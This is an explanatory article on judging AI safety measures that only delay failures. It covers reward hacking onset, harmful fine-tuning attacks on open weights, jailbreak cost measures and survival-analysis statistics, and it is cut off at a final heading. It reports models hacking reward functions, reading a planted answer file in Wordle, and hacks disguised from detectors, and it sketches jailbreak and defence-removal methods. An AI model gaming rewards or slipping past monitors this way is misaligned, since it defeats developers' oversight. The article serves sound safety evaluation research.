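# Judging AI safety measures that delay failures instead of preventing them

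## What it means to delay a safety failure

Some safety measures for AI systems aim to stop a failure altogether, but many only postpone it, so that the model still fails after more training or more work by an attacker. A delay is the extra time, effort or training before a failure occurs, compared with the same system without the measure. Prevention means keeping the failure below an accepted level however long the pressure on the system lasts.

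Suppose a developer trains a model against an automated score, and the model eventually learns to cheat the score. A new measure lets training run three times as long before the cheating starts. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian et al., 2025) reported a gain of this size for one technique. With enough further training, the model still cheats. Whether the measure improves safety depends largely on who decides when training stops. The same question arises for measures against deliberate misuse, where the developer often has no say in when training stops.

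### How models fail under pressure

Training a language model changes its weights, the very large set of numbers that make it up, in small increments called training steps. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a reward function scores them, and each step makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to do the scoring. Human annotators pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher. The language model then trains against those scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

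The score is an imperfect stand-in for what people want. Bukharin and colleagues found that leading reward models gave high scores to answers with no punctuation and to answers with random text in the middle. Reward hacking means earning high reward in training by exploiting a flaw like this instead of doing the task. It often starts late. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a pattern in which the score and the true quality rise together for a while, and then the quality collapses while the score keeps rising.

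Other failures begin with a person who wants the model to misbehave. A safeguard is a property built into a model to block harmful use, such as a trained refusal to give bomb-making instructions or a lack of dangerous knowledge. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to help with a request it was trained to refuse, without changing its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives examples such as writing the request in Morse code and splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking questions. In a fine-tuning attack, the attacker changes the weights of a model that a company has released or lets customers adapt, training it further to remove a safeguard. The training data is typically harmful questions with helpful answers.

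Developers often respond with adversarial training, in which they construct attacks against their own system and train it to resist them. Bengio and colleagues describe the result as a "cat and mouse" game, because developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it. Developers can also use adversarial training on reward models, where an attack is a bad answer that gets a high score. Bukharin and colleagues and *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) both report that it makes reward models harder to exploit.

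### Strong and weak resistance

For fine-tuning attacks, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, put the difference between delay and prevention into symbols. Their attacker has a model, a set of harmful training examples and a limited budget: enough compute for some number of training steps, too little to train a large model from scratch. The defender modifies the model before release, which they call immunization. The defender also chooses a measure of harmfulness, f, such as a classifier that rates the model's answers, and a threshold, φ, the most harmfulness that the defender will accept. Write M(t) for the protected model after t steps of the attack. In slightly simplified notation, the two conditions are:

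- Strong resistance: f(M(t)) ≤ φ for every t, with no upper limit.
- Weak resistance: f(M(t)) ≤ φ for every t up to B, where B is at least as many steps as the attacker can afford.

Under strong resistance, harmfulness stays at or under the threshold however long the attacker trains. Under weak resistance it will cross the threshold eventually, and the defender tries to push that moment beyond the attacker's budget. (The printed formula for weak resistance takes the maximum of f over t, which read literally is the strong condition again. The version here follows the paper's prose.)

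Time to failure makes strong and weak resistance easier to compare. It is the amount of pressure applied before a system first crosses the failure threshold, here the first t at which f(M(t)) exceeds φ. It is infinite under strong resistance and longer than B under weak resistance. The delay is the time to failure with the measure minus the time to failure without it. A large delay does not guarantee even weak resistance. If an unprotected model fails after 15 steps and a defence multiplies that by ten, an attacker who can run 200 steps still succeeds. Time to failure without the measure can be very short. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues review earlier work in which less than $200 of training brought refusal rates close to zero on a series of Meta's openly released Llama 2 models.

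Three further conditions prevent a defender from achieving resistance by ruining the model or preparing for only one dataset. Stability requires the protected model to do about as well as the original on harmless tasks. Generalization requires the resistance to hold against harmful examples the defender did not use. Trainability, which the paper treats as optional, requires harmless fine-tuning to still work in about the same number of steps.

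The paper includes a small demonstration in which a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model was immunized and then attacked with 75 steps of harmful training. GPT-4 rated the model's answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The threshold was 1.22, the original model's average rating before any attack. After 75 steps the protected model still scored 1.22, but it had also stopped writing sentences (one answer began "a the the whole of your own"), which presumably helps explain the low score. The paper treats this result as too little evidence to establish either weak or strong resistance. Establishing weak resistance would require much longer runs, to find the step at which the defence breaks, and the paper suggests that strong resistance will need a theoretical argument. That seems right, because a defence that survives a test of any finite length could still fail one step later.

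Longer tests tend to find the point at which a defence fails. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) attacked a model protected by their own method, BECON, and models protected by two earlier defences, TAR and RepNoise. The figures are the percentage of answers to malicious prompts that a moderation model flagged as harmful after a given number of passes through the attacker's data.

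| Defence | 5 passes | 10 passes | 20 passes | 50 passes | 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.63 | 50.64 | 54.51 | 55.08 | 54.94 |
| RepNoise | 13.02 | 16.31 | 15.74 | 43.35 | 55.79 |
| BECON | 1.00 | 3.43 | 27.47 | 50.21 | 52.50 |

All three end with roughly the same result, and Nguyen and colleagues write that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning "rather than preventing it". Which defence lasts longest depends on the threshold. If the defender accepts at most 10 percent, BECON stays within the limit for ten passes, while RepNoise exceeds it by the fifth. At 20 percent, RepNoise lasts longer and is still under the limit after twenty passes, when BECON is over it.

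Nguyen and colleagues suspect that current defences share a limit. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves one for a broad class of defences, those that make training converge slowly. The paper's own defence distorts the weights so that ordinary training becomes unstable, while the model's outputs stay the same. An attacker who knows how this works can undo it by splitting each distorted layer into several milder ones, though the model's size then grows in proportion to the number of splits. The paper states that no known method definitively prevents harmful training of openly released weights. Defenders of such models can therefore realistically aim only for weak resistance at present.

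### Reward hacking and jailbreaks

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues limit their framework to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. The distinction also applies to other failures, with some adjustment.

For reward hacking, the nearest thing to strong resistance is what Skalse and colleagues call an unhackable proxy. A proxy is the reward that training uses, as opposed to the true reward that the developer cares about. The pair is hackable if the proxy ranks one policy, or way of behaving, above another and the true reward ranks them the other way round. Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. If the robot gets reward only for the attic, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, but the owner would prefer the two rooms. If it gets reward for the attic and the bedroom,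 no such reversal can occur, as long as the robot cleans each room completely or not at all.

Once the robot may act at random, this second proxy becomes hackable too. Always cleaning only the attic earns 1, while always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic nine times in ten earns 0.9 on average but leaves the house cleaner. Skalse and colleagues prove that across all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. They acknowledge that their definition is strict. A hackable proxy does not necessarily lead to hacking in a given run, because training may never reach the bad policies. But a proxy can almost never be guaranteed unhackable, and they conclude that in practice developers must restrict the possible policies or limit the optimization.

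The weak version applies when the developer limits optimization. It requires onset, the first training step at which reward hacking reaches the failure threshold, to come after the last step the developer plans to take. *SimHack* (2026), a method for predicting onset before a run begins, sets the threshold at hacking in half of the model's sampled attempts.

For jailbreaks, strong resistance would mean that no input ever works, and weak resistance that none works within a given number of attempts or hours of effort. The weights stay fixed here, so a failed attempt leaves the model unchanged, but the attacker can learn from it what to try next. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers consistently find new ways through, even against state-of-the-art models, and that success rates have been falling but remain relatively high. Those rates are measured for a given attack budget. For example,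 one series of developers' results on prompt injection, a related attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, gives the rate of success within ten attempts.

### Who decides when the pressure stops

A developer sets the number of steps in its own training run. Suppose hacking begins at step 1,000 without a safety measure and at step 3,000 with it. If the developer needs 2,000 steps, delaying hacking is as good as preventing it, because the run ends before hacking begins. If the developer needs 500 steps, or 5,000, the same delay makes no difference to whether the finished model hacks.

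This control is worth less if nobody notices the failure, because the developer has to know at which step to stop. Bukharin and colleagues point out that human evaluation is costly and easily misses small misalignments. *SimHack* says reinforcement learning can discover a rare hack and rapidly amplify it.

A defender can only estimate an attacker's budget, and how much the defender can influence it depends on the attacker's access to the model. A company that offers fine-tuning as a paid service runs the training itself, so it can filter the data and charge for training steps. A company that hosts a chatbot can cut off a user who keeps trying jailbreaks. A developer that publishes the weights loses these controls. Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot recall weights after release. The attacker then chooses the data, the settings and the number of training steps in private.

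Rosati, Zeng and colleagues distinguish a "safety regime", in which a defence guards against accidental misuse, from a "security regime", in which it faces motivated attackers of varying skill and budget. Slowing harmful training is useful in the safety regime, because people who aren't trying to break a safeguard will rarely look for a way around it. In the security regime, Rosati and colleagues say it adds practical friction but offers only limited security guarantees.

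### A security gain or false comfort

On one view, a delay is an ordinary gain in security. Every attacker has limited resources, and a defence works if breaking it takes more than the attacker has, even if a better-resourced attacker could succeed. The defence doesn't have to withstand unlimited resources, because an attacker who can train a comparable model from scratch has little need to break this one. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues leave that attacker out of their framework as a problem for the governance of computing power. The defence therefore only needs to make breaking the model take more resources than getting the same harmful capability some other way.

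On the opposing view, a measured delay gives false comfort because attackers keep trying after the test ends and change their methods. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four immunization methods, mostly for image models, by changing one feature of the expected attack at a time: the harmful data, the training settings, or the starting weights, which an attacker can rescale without changing what the model does. Protection dropped substantially. In some cases immunization caused no delay, and the model relearned the forbidden capability at least as quickly as an unprotected one. Li and colleagues warn of a "false sense of security" when developers test only against the attacker they had in mind. They also observe that efficient fine-tuning techniques have made adaptation much cheaper, which means the same budget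 buys more training steps.

Both camps could accept every number in the BECON results. The model answers 1 percent of malicious prompts harmfully after an attacker makes five passes through their data and half of them after fifty, so how safe it seems depends on how many passes someone expects. The camps disagree about B, the attacker's budget, and about whether a time to failure measured against a test attacker holds for a real one. Experiments that give the test attacker more options can help resolve the second disagreement, but testing the model can't settle the first because it is a judgement about people and money.

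## Defining the failure and choosing how to count time

Before measuring time to failure, a researcher has to decide what counts as a failure and which unit to measure time in. Either choice can determine which of two safety measures looks better.

### What counts as a failure

Defining the failure starts with deciding which individual outputs count as one. In one set of coding problems in *SimHack*, the model can write its own test function and earn full reward by passing it. Under the labelling rules, an output is a hack if the code passes the model's own tests but fails the real ones, or if the code is correct but the model's tests are so weak that a placeholder answer would pass. A definition that left out the correct solutions would show less hacking and a later onset in the same run. Fine-tuning attacks raise the similar question of whether to count a model as failed if it answers harmful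 questions but has lost much of its capability.

The next decision is how many bad outputs count as a failure. Researchers have set the threshold at the first bad output, at a sustained rate of bad outputs, or at the point where most outputs are bad.

Timing the first occurrence makes sense when even one failure is unacceptable. If a jailbreak produces usable instructions for a weapon, the success rate of later attempts matters little. In training, though, the time of the first hack depends on how many outputs the model produces. If each output is a hack with probability p, the chance of at least one hack among n outputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1 percent, that is 23 percent with 256 outputs and 64 percent with 1,024, although the model's tendency to hack is the same in both cases.

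EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, suggests comparing the hack rate with the total number of outputs in a run. The runs in *SimHack* averaged about 59,000 outputs. A hack that occurs once in a million outputs would probably never appear in such a run, so training would have no hack to reinforce. EleutherAI adds that rates this low are hard to estimate because many texts could count as a hack.

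Defining failure as a sustained hack rate filters out isolated hacks and noisy measurements. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a coding model on an incomplete set of tests and dated the start of hacking to the first time the hack rate was at least 25 percent at two evaluations in a row. That happened near step 164. A majority threshold, like the 50 percent in *SimHack*, is reached only when hacking dominates.

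### When one hack predicts the next

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on whether a first hack is worth counting. Language models played text games with access to a simulated filesystem that contained a planted file with the answer. Software flagged every read of that file, so nobody had to judge whether a hack took place.

One experiment used Wordle, a game of guessing a five-letter word. Three models (GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each played 20 trajectories of ten games, remembering the earlier games in the same trajectory. Two other models never hacked in this set-up. The weights stayed fixed throughout, so time is counted in games played. The three models often played several games, winning some and losing others, before they first opened the file. Once a model had hacked, it almost always hacked again.

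This supports counting first occurrences in long-running agents. If every game after the first hack is also a hack, a model that starts hacking in game three of a ten-game trajectory hacks eight times, so the total adds no information beyond when the first hack occurred. Roth and colleagues accordingly mark a whole trajectory as hacked if any game in it contains a hack. The result also means that testing one game per trajectory would miss many of these failures, and that the 200 games per model provide only 20 independent observations of when hacking starts.

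This doesn't carry over to training without adjustment. The repetition probably depends on memory, since a model that has already found the file can find it again more easily. Outputs sampled at the same training step share no memory, so one hack among 256 doesn't make the other 255 any more likely to be hacks, though it may shift the next step's outputs if training rewards it.

A first hack can also be innocent. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model may open a file out of curiosity, and their standard Wordle prompt doesn't forbid reading other files. They treat repeated hacks as evidence that the behaviour is deliberate. For an agent with memory, a reasonable compromise is to count a failure only if a second hack follows the first, but to date it to the first.

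### How the threshold moves the onset

A simple model shows how much the threshold matters in training. Suppose that every step multiplies the odds of a hack by the same factor. The odds are p/(1 − p), where p is the share of outputs that are hacks, and the natural logarithm of the odds is called the logit. If the logit starts at logit(p₀) and rises by r per step, it reaches the threshold φ at

onset = (logit(φ) − logit(p₀)) / r.

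If the starting share is 0.1 percent, whose logit is −6.9, and r = 0.1, the odds grow by about 10.5 percent per step. The logits of 1, 10 and 50 percent are −4.6, −2.2 and 0, so onset comes at about step 23, 47 or 69, depending only on which of these thresholds the researcher picked.

Changing the threshold can also reverse a comparison, as it did between BECON and RepNoise. The table adds two hypothetical safety measures, one that halves the growth rate and one that cuts the starting share a hundredfold.

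| Onset, in steps | 1% threshold | 10% threshold | 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety measure | 23 | 47 | 69 |
| Growth rate halved | 46 | 94 | 138 |
| Starting share cut a hundredfold | 69 | 93 | 115 |

With a threshold of 1 percent, cutting the starting share looks clearly better than halving the growth rate. At 10 percent the two are about equal, and at 50 percent halving the growth rate is better.

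A low threshold gives earlier warning but a less precise date. With 256 outputs per step, random variation in the measured share equals about six steps of growth at the 1 percent threshold and about one step at 50 percent. But in this model, training has produced about two dozen hacks by the time the share reaches 1 percent and roughly 1,800 by 50 percent, and it has probably rewarded most of them.

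Real runs can be just as sensitive. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a model against an AI judge to which they had added a known flaw, such as a bonus for a certain output format. They scored each output with and without the bonus. Onset required a large enough gap between the two scores and enough high-scoring outputs with the rewarded feature, and they tried 12 pairs of thresholds for these conditions. Across these pairs, onset ranged from step 301 to step 443 in a run with the format bonus, and from step 91 to step 95 in a run that rewarded particular words in answers to health questions.

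The format hack spread slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 percent of outputs. In the constant-growth model, that means an r of about 0.004. When growth is slower, the measured onset varies more with the choice of threshold. So if a safety measure slows the growth of hacking, its measured result also depends more on the threshold.

### Where constant growth breaks down

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) provides a rough check of the model. The company trained a small Llama model to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one word in each run. The last column here gives the growth rate r that would produce the observed result.

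| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps to reach 50% | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 0.22 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 0.23 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 0.12 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 | 0.13 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | 0.06 |

If growth were constant and equal across words, the last column would show one number. It nearly does for the two commonest words, but at their rate "Tuesday" would have reached half of the stories by about step 28. It was at 47.7 percent when the run ended at step 100. (A sixth word, "whisper", was in 84 percent of stories before training, so its time to failure was zero.)

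Prime Intellect's explanation is that an early search phase takes up most of the time when a hack is rare. The arithmetic supports this, since with 128 stories per batch, about four batches in five would at first contain no "Tuesday", and training can't reinforce a word that never appears. But the words differ in more than rarity. "Copper" fits easily into a forest story, while "Tuesday" pushed the model towards a different kind of story. The starting shares are also uncertain. All are whole multiples of 1/640, which suggests that they come from 640 sample stories and that "Tuesday" appeared in just one.

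There is also a theoretical reason to expect the rate to change. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study an idealized form of training in which an automatic checker accepts all correct answers and some wrong ones. They track the odds that an accepted answer is a hack. The logarithm of those odds grows at a rate of

a(1 − a) × (leakage + hack bias),

where a is the share of all answers that the checker accepts. Hack bias is the push that comes from rewarding the hacks themselves, and, other things equal, it strengthens as they become more common. Leakage is positive when the changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. It can be negative, and if it is negative enough the hacks' share shrinks. The factor a(1 − a) slows everything down when the checker accepts almost every answer or almost none.

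The constant-growth model therefore helps explain the effect of a threshold, but it predicts onset poorly. *SimHack* found that a model with a higher hack rate before training can take longer to reach onset.

### Choosing a clock

The clock is the unit in which time to failure is counted. Each of the common ones leaves something out.

| Clock | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | Updates to the weights | How large each update is and how many outputs it uses |
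| Sampled outputs | Chances for the model to find a hack | How strongly training responds to each output |
| Distance from the starting model | How much the model's behaviour has changed | The direction of the change and its cost |
| Attempts | Separate tries at a jailbreak | How long each try takes |
| Conversation turns | Messages sent to the model | Preparation between messages |
| Expert hours | Skilled labour | The experts' ability and tools |
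| Compute | Processing, for example in GPU-hours | Labour |
| Money | Anything with a price | Changes in prices |

The unit used to count time can change which run appears to last longer. Suppose one run fails at step 100 with 256 outputs per step and another fails at step 60 with 512. The first run lasts longer in steps, but the second lasts longer in outputs, failing after 30,720 rather than 25,600. The runs in *SimHack* used between 128 and 1,024 outputs per step, so a difference this large is realistic. Sampling more outputs for each prompt could make failure start after fewer steps, probably because a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare hack that training can then reinforce.

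Step counts also mislead when steps differ in size. Halving the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, may double the number of steps before hacking starts. It may also double the number of steps the model needs to learn the task, in which case the developer has gained nothing. Measuring distance from the starting model helps to reveal this. The usual metric is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the starting model's probability, over outputs sampled from the trained model. If hacking begins at the same distance with and without the safety measure, the measure has probably just slowed training. Distance is less informative for safety measures that explicitly penalize drift, because they are designed to keep the distance small.

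Measuring a delay in compute accounts for how much each step uses. Based on the totals in *SimHack*, a step took about 0.25 GPU-hours on the larger of its two models and about 0.06 on the smaller. A hundred extra steps without hacking therefore represent more than four times as much compute on the larger model.

For jailbreaks, counting attempts and counting turns can also rank models differently. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, gave an automated attacker up to ten strategies per task, with up to ten turns of conversation for each. They object that a plain success rate ignores how much effort an attack takes, and they count the strategies tried before the first success. That count is the same whether the first strategy succeeds on its second turn or its ninth. Suppose one model gives in to the third strategy of an attacker who switches quickly, spending two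 turns on each, while another model gives in to the first strategy after nine turns. The first model lasted for more strategies but fewer turns, six against nine.

*Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) measures time only in turns. It counts the rounds of pressure, up to eight, before a model gives its first wrong answer. It includes only conversations that began with a correct answer, so that none counts as a failure before the pressure begins.

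Expert hours and money come closer to what limits a real attacker. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that the expert time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares models by dollar cost. Testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but found no universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Dollar figures make different kinds of attack comparable, but they become outdated as computing gets cheaper and attackers share methods.

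Time is usually best counted in the resource that runs out first for whoever is applying the pressure. For a developer, that is often compute or training steps. For someone attacking a hosted chatbot, it may be the number of attempts they can make before the company closes the account. For someone with a copy of the weights, it is more likely to be skilled labour or money.

### Checking the failure detector

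A safety measure that hides failures looks like one that delays them. In the constant-growth model, a measure might leave hacking unchanged but lead the AI to disguise four hacks in five. The detector would then report a share of 10 percent only when the true share was 50 percent, so with a 10 percent threshold the recorded onset would move from step 47 to step 69. With a 50 percent threshold, the detector would never record a failure, because the share it reports cannot exceed 20 percent. When the threshold is low, false alarms can make the recorded onset too early. If a detector flags 2 percent of honest outputs and the threshold is 1 percent, it records a failure at step zero even for an AI that never hacks.

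Wang and colleagues tested how well detectors find the onset of hacking from training logs alone. For the run with the format bonus, eight detectors gave onsets ranging from step 121 to step 437. All six runs contained hacking, but two of the detectors, simple monitors that examined each step in isolation, each found none in three of the runs.

More logging doesn't necessarily help. Moya and colleagues prove that nobody can tell from a training record of prompts, outputs and the checker's verdicts alone whether the checker is accepting wrong answers. The checker could give the same verdicts in a case where every accepted answer is right and in a case where some are wrong. Training would then proceed identically and leave the same record, so any monitor that uses only this record must raise the alarm equally often in both cases. The proof assumes that nobody has other information about which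 answers are right. A person or a stricter test can provide that information by auditing a sample of accepted answers. The audit should cover runs with and without the safety measure, because a detector that works well on ordinary hacks may miss the hacks that remain when the measure is used.

Even an accurate count of hacks can make a problem look solved when it is only dormant. Around step 180, Beigi and colleagues switched a copy of their hacking model to the complete tests, and its hack rate fell from 40 percent to 3 percent. After 80 steps they brought back the incomplete tests, and hacking reached a sustained 25 percent in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. To run the same check on any measure that lowers the hack rate, researchers can remove the measure and count the steps until hacking returns.

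## Estimating the delay and telling a later failure from a rarer one

To estimate a delay, a researcher runs a test several times with and without the safety measure and compares the times to failure. Often some runs end before they fail, and statisticians call these censored runs. If a run ends at step 400 without failing, it might have failed at step 401 or never, so the researcher knows only that its time to failure is longer than 400 steps.

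Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends with some patients still alive, and they handle it with methods called survival analysis. *An Introduction to Survival Statistics* notes that "death" in these methods can stand for any event that either happens or doesn't, such as a relapse into smoking.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher trains a model ten times without a safety measure and ten times with it, for up to 400 steps each. Only the random seed differs within each group. The seed is a number that fixes chance details such as the order of the training data. Hacking reaches the failure threshold at these (invented) steps:

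| Group | Steps at which the runs fail |
|---|---|
| No safety measure | 60, 70, 80, 80, 90, 100, 110, 120, 140, 180 |
| With the measure | 110, 130, 150, 180, 220, 280, and four runs that have not failed at 400 |

The unprotected runs fail at step 103 on average. The average for the ten protected runs can't be calculated yet because four of their failure times are missing. Dropping those four runs gives an average of 178 and an apparent delay of 75 steps, which is too low because it excludes the runs in which the measure did best. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* (Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz, 2024) measured this error in a simulation of 1,000 patients, about 31 percent of them censored. The true median survival time was 25. Dropping the censored patients gave an estimate of 22.1, while the standard method gave 25.1.

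The standard method estimates a survival curve, which plots the share of runs that have not yet failed against the clock. The protected group's curve starts at 100 percent, drops to 90 percent at step 110 and reaches 40 percent at step 280, where it stays until the test ends. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, named after the two statisticians who introduced it, is a way to calculate this curve when runs end at different times. Each time a failure occurs, the researcher multiplies the current share by

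1 − (runs failing at this step / runs still under observation just before it).

If every run either fails or reaches step 400, this formula gives the same answer as counting. It matters when a run stops early without failing. Suppose a hardware fault crashes one of the four runs that never fail at step 200, when 60 percent of the runs have survived. Five runs remain under observation. One of the five fails at step 220, so the share falls to 60 × 4/5 = 48 percent. One of the remaining four fails at step 280, and the share falls to 48 × 3/4 = 36 percent.

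The estimated share surviving to step 400 is therefore 36 percent instead of 40. Treating the crash as a failure would give 30 percent, and leaving out the crashed run would give 33 percent. The Kaplan–Meier estimate uses the 200 steps the crashed run completed, then assumes that it was as likely to survive from there as the five runs still going. Three of those five reached step 400, so the crashed run counts as three-fifths of a survivor.

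### When a run stops for a reason

*Survival Analysis Part I* calls this assumption uninformative censoring. It is reasonable if a hardware fault ended the run, but not if the researcher stopped it because its outputs had started to look suspicious. That run was probably close to failing, so the estimate would be too optimistic.

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, count how many responses a model gives to a prompt before one is unsafe. Some prompts produce an unsafe response perhaps once in a million samples, so most tests end without one. For each prompt, the method gives a lower bound on when the first unsafe response will come, not an exact time. The bound can be set, for example, to hold for about 90 percent of new prompts. Testers may give some prompts more samples than others, but they have to decide this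 before sampling starts. If they adjust the number in light of the responses, the statistical guarantee no longer holds.

A run can also end in a way that makes the failure impossible. Suppose the run at step 200 doesn't crash, but the model collapses and produces only gibberish from then on. It will never hack, so its chance of hacking later isn't the same as the other runs'. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which assumes that it is, would put the share of runs that hack by step 400 at 64 percent instead of the correct 60. Statisticians call the collapse a competing event. Alligon and colleagues describe a study of bone-marrow and stem-cell transplants that treated deaths as censored and put the five-year risk of relapse at 51.5 percent. The correct method gave 31.6 percent. Researchers testing a safety measure should report how many runs collapsed as well as how many hacked, since a measure that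 ruins the model would otherwise get credit for preventing failures.

### Summarizing the two curves

One summary is the median, the first step by which at least half of the runs have failed. It is 90 without the measure and 220 with it, a delay of 130 steps. The median is easy to calculate because it doesn't depend on how long the unfailed runs last, but this also means it can't reflect how long they last. It would still be 220 if all four unfailed runs had failed at step 281.

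A median time to failure also doesn't exist until half of the runs have failed. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) tested language models on a version of the marshmallow test, in which an agent can take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one. The paper's summary gives a median time to failure of 17 steps, although 82 percent of the 84,540 agents waited until the end. Because fewer than half failed, this figure must describe something else, possibly an average across subgroups.

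Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, describe an alternative that uses the whole survival curve up to a fixed horizon. It is the mean time to failure up to that horizon, which equals the area under the curve. With a horizon of 400 steps, a run that has not failed by then counts as 400. The protected group's mean is then 267 steps, compared with 103 for the unprotected group, so the safety measure added an average of 164 steps without hacking over the first 400. If the hardware fault occurs, the protected mean falls only slightly, to 261.

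The gain depends on the horizon, so the horizon has to be reported with it. With a horizon of 200 steps, the protected mean is 177 and the gain is only 74. With a horizon of 800, the gain is 324 if the four surviving runs never fail. The ordinary mean time to failure is at least 267, and it is infinite if any run never fails. For jailbreaks, Talokar and colleagues use a measure that runs in the opposite direction. They plot the share of harmful tasks on which the attacker has already succeeded against the number of strategies, up to a fixed limit, and take the area under the curve, so a higher value means earlier jailbreaks.

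### What a hazard ratio assumes

Medical trials most often report a hazard ratio. The hazard is the chance of failing at the next moment, given no failure so far, and the ratio is the hazard with the treatment divided by the hazard without it. Researchers usually estimate it with a Cox model, which lets the hazard change over time but assumes that the ratio stays the same.

In the worked example, a Cox model gives a hazard ratio of about 0.13 or 0.14, depending on how the software handles ties, but the protected model's median time to failure is only about 2.4 times as long. Cutting the hazard to one-seventh would make runs last seven times as long if the hazard were constant, but even a large cut adds relatively little time when the hazard rises quickly, as it does here. No unprotected run fails before step 60, and then all ten fail within 120 steps.

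A hazard can also fall without any single run becoming safer, because the most vulnerable runs fail first, so the remaining runs are sturdier. In jailbreak tests, a similar mix of easy and hard requests can make success follow a power law in the number of attempts. Bogdanov and colleagues found that 6.2 percent of all agents took the reward at the first step and that the risk was low afterward. But the pattern varied by model. GPT-4o mini had a nearly flat hazard, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed mostly at the start, and Llama 3.1 8B had a second peak late on. A single ratio comparing two of these models would hide most of the difference.

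Dehbi, Royston and Hackshaw (2017), in *Life expectancy difference and life expectancy ratio*, give medical examples of how a single hazard ratio can mislead. In a trial of a drug for mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, patients on the drug did slightly worse for the first ten months and better afterwards, but the overall hazard ratio of 0.68 suggested a benefit throughout. A safety measure with this pattern would harm a developer who only trains for a short time. In a melanoma trial, the hazard ratio was 0.57, but median survival without progression rose only from 2.7 to 2.9 months. The mean up to the horizon rose more, from 3.6 to 5.4 months, because the benefit came after the median. When the effect changes over time, Dehbi and colleagues recommend reporting the difference in means separately for an early and a late period.

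### Testing the assumption on conversations

*Time-To-Inconsistency* applies these methods to nine language models and checks whether the Cox assumption holds. The user pushes back against a correct answer up to eight times, for example by asking "Are you sure?", claiming to be an expert, or saying that most people disagree. A conversation with no wrong answer after eight rounds is censored.

The paper relates the hazard to how much the conversation changes direction. One measure compares the wording of each prompt with that of the previous prompt, and another adds up these changes over the conversation. An abrupt change sharply increased the estimated risk of a wrong answer. But this effect varied from round to round, which violates the Cox model's assumption that it stays constant (p = 0.032).

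The paper therefore also fits accelerated failure time models, in which a risk factor multiplies the time to failure instead of the hazard. A factor of 0.5 means that failure comes in half the time, which is more useful for measuring a delay. These models also appeared to predict survival much better, with an average squared error of about 0.18 compared with 0.34 for the Cox models.

Some of that advantage is probably an artefact. At round eight, one of the accelerated models has an error of 0.000, although 52 of the 140 test conversations had not failed by then. If the error was calculated correctly, the model must have identified all 52 with near certainty, but it orders only about 87 percent of comparable pairs of conversations correctly. The calculation may have dropped the censored conversations or counted them as failures in round eight, in which case a model that predicted failure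 for every conversation would score perfectly. The accelerated models already had a smaller advantage by round three (about 0.255 compared with 0.305).

The paper's finding that a larger total change over the conversation protects the model, which it suggests is a sign that models adapt, also needs caution. The total can only grow as a conversation continues, so longer conversations can have larger totals even if change has no protective effect. This error is called immortal-time bias, and Alligon and colleagues describe a well-known case. A study found that actors who won an Academy Award lived almost four years longer than their less successful peers, but an actor has to live long enough to win one, and a reanalysis found no significant difference. A Cox model can avoid the problem by comparing conversations at the same round, and the paper's Cox models do show a protective effect. The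 accelerated models, which the paper uses to confirm that effect, summarize each whole conversation and are more exposed to the bias. The paper also reports that the quarter of conversations with the most total change failed early, after a median of 4.2 rounds, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect.

The experiment also limited each conversation to eight rounds. In more than a third of them, the model had not failed by the end, and the experiment doesn't show whether it would have failed in a ninth round. It used a fixed set of eight tactics, so it also can't show how well a model would resist a person who adapts.

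### How much runs vary by chance

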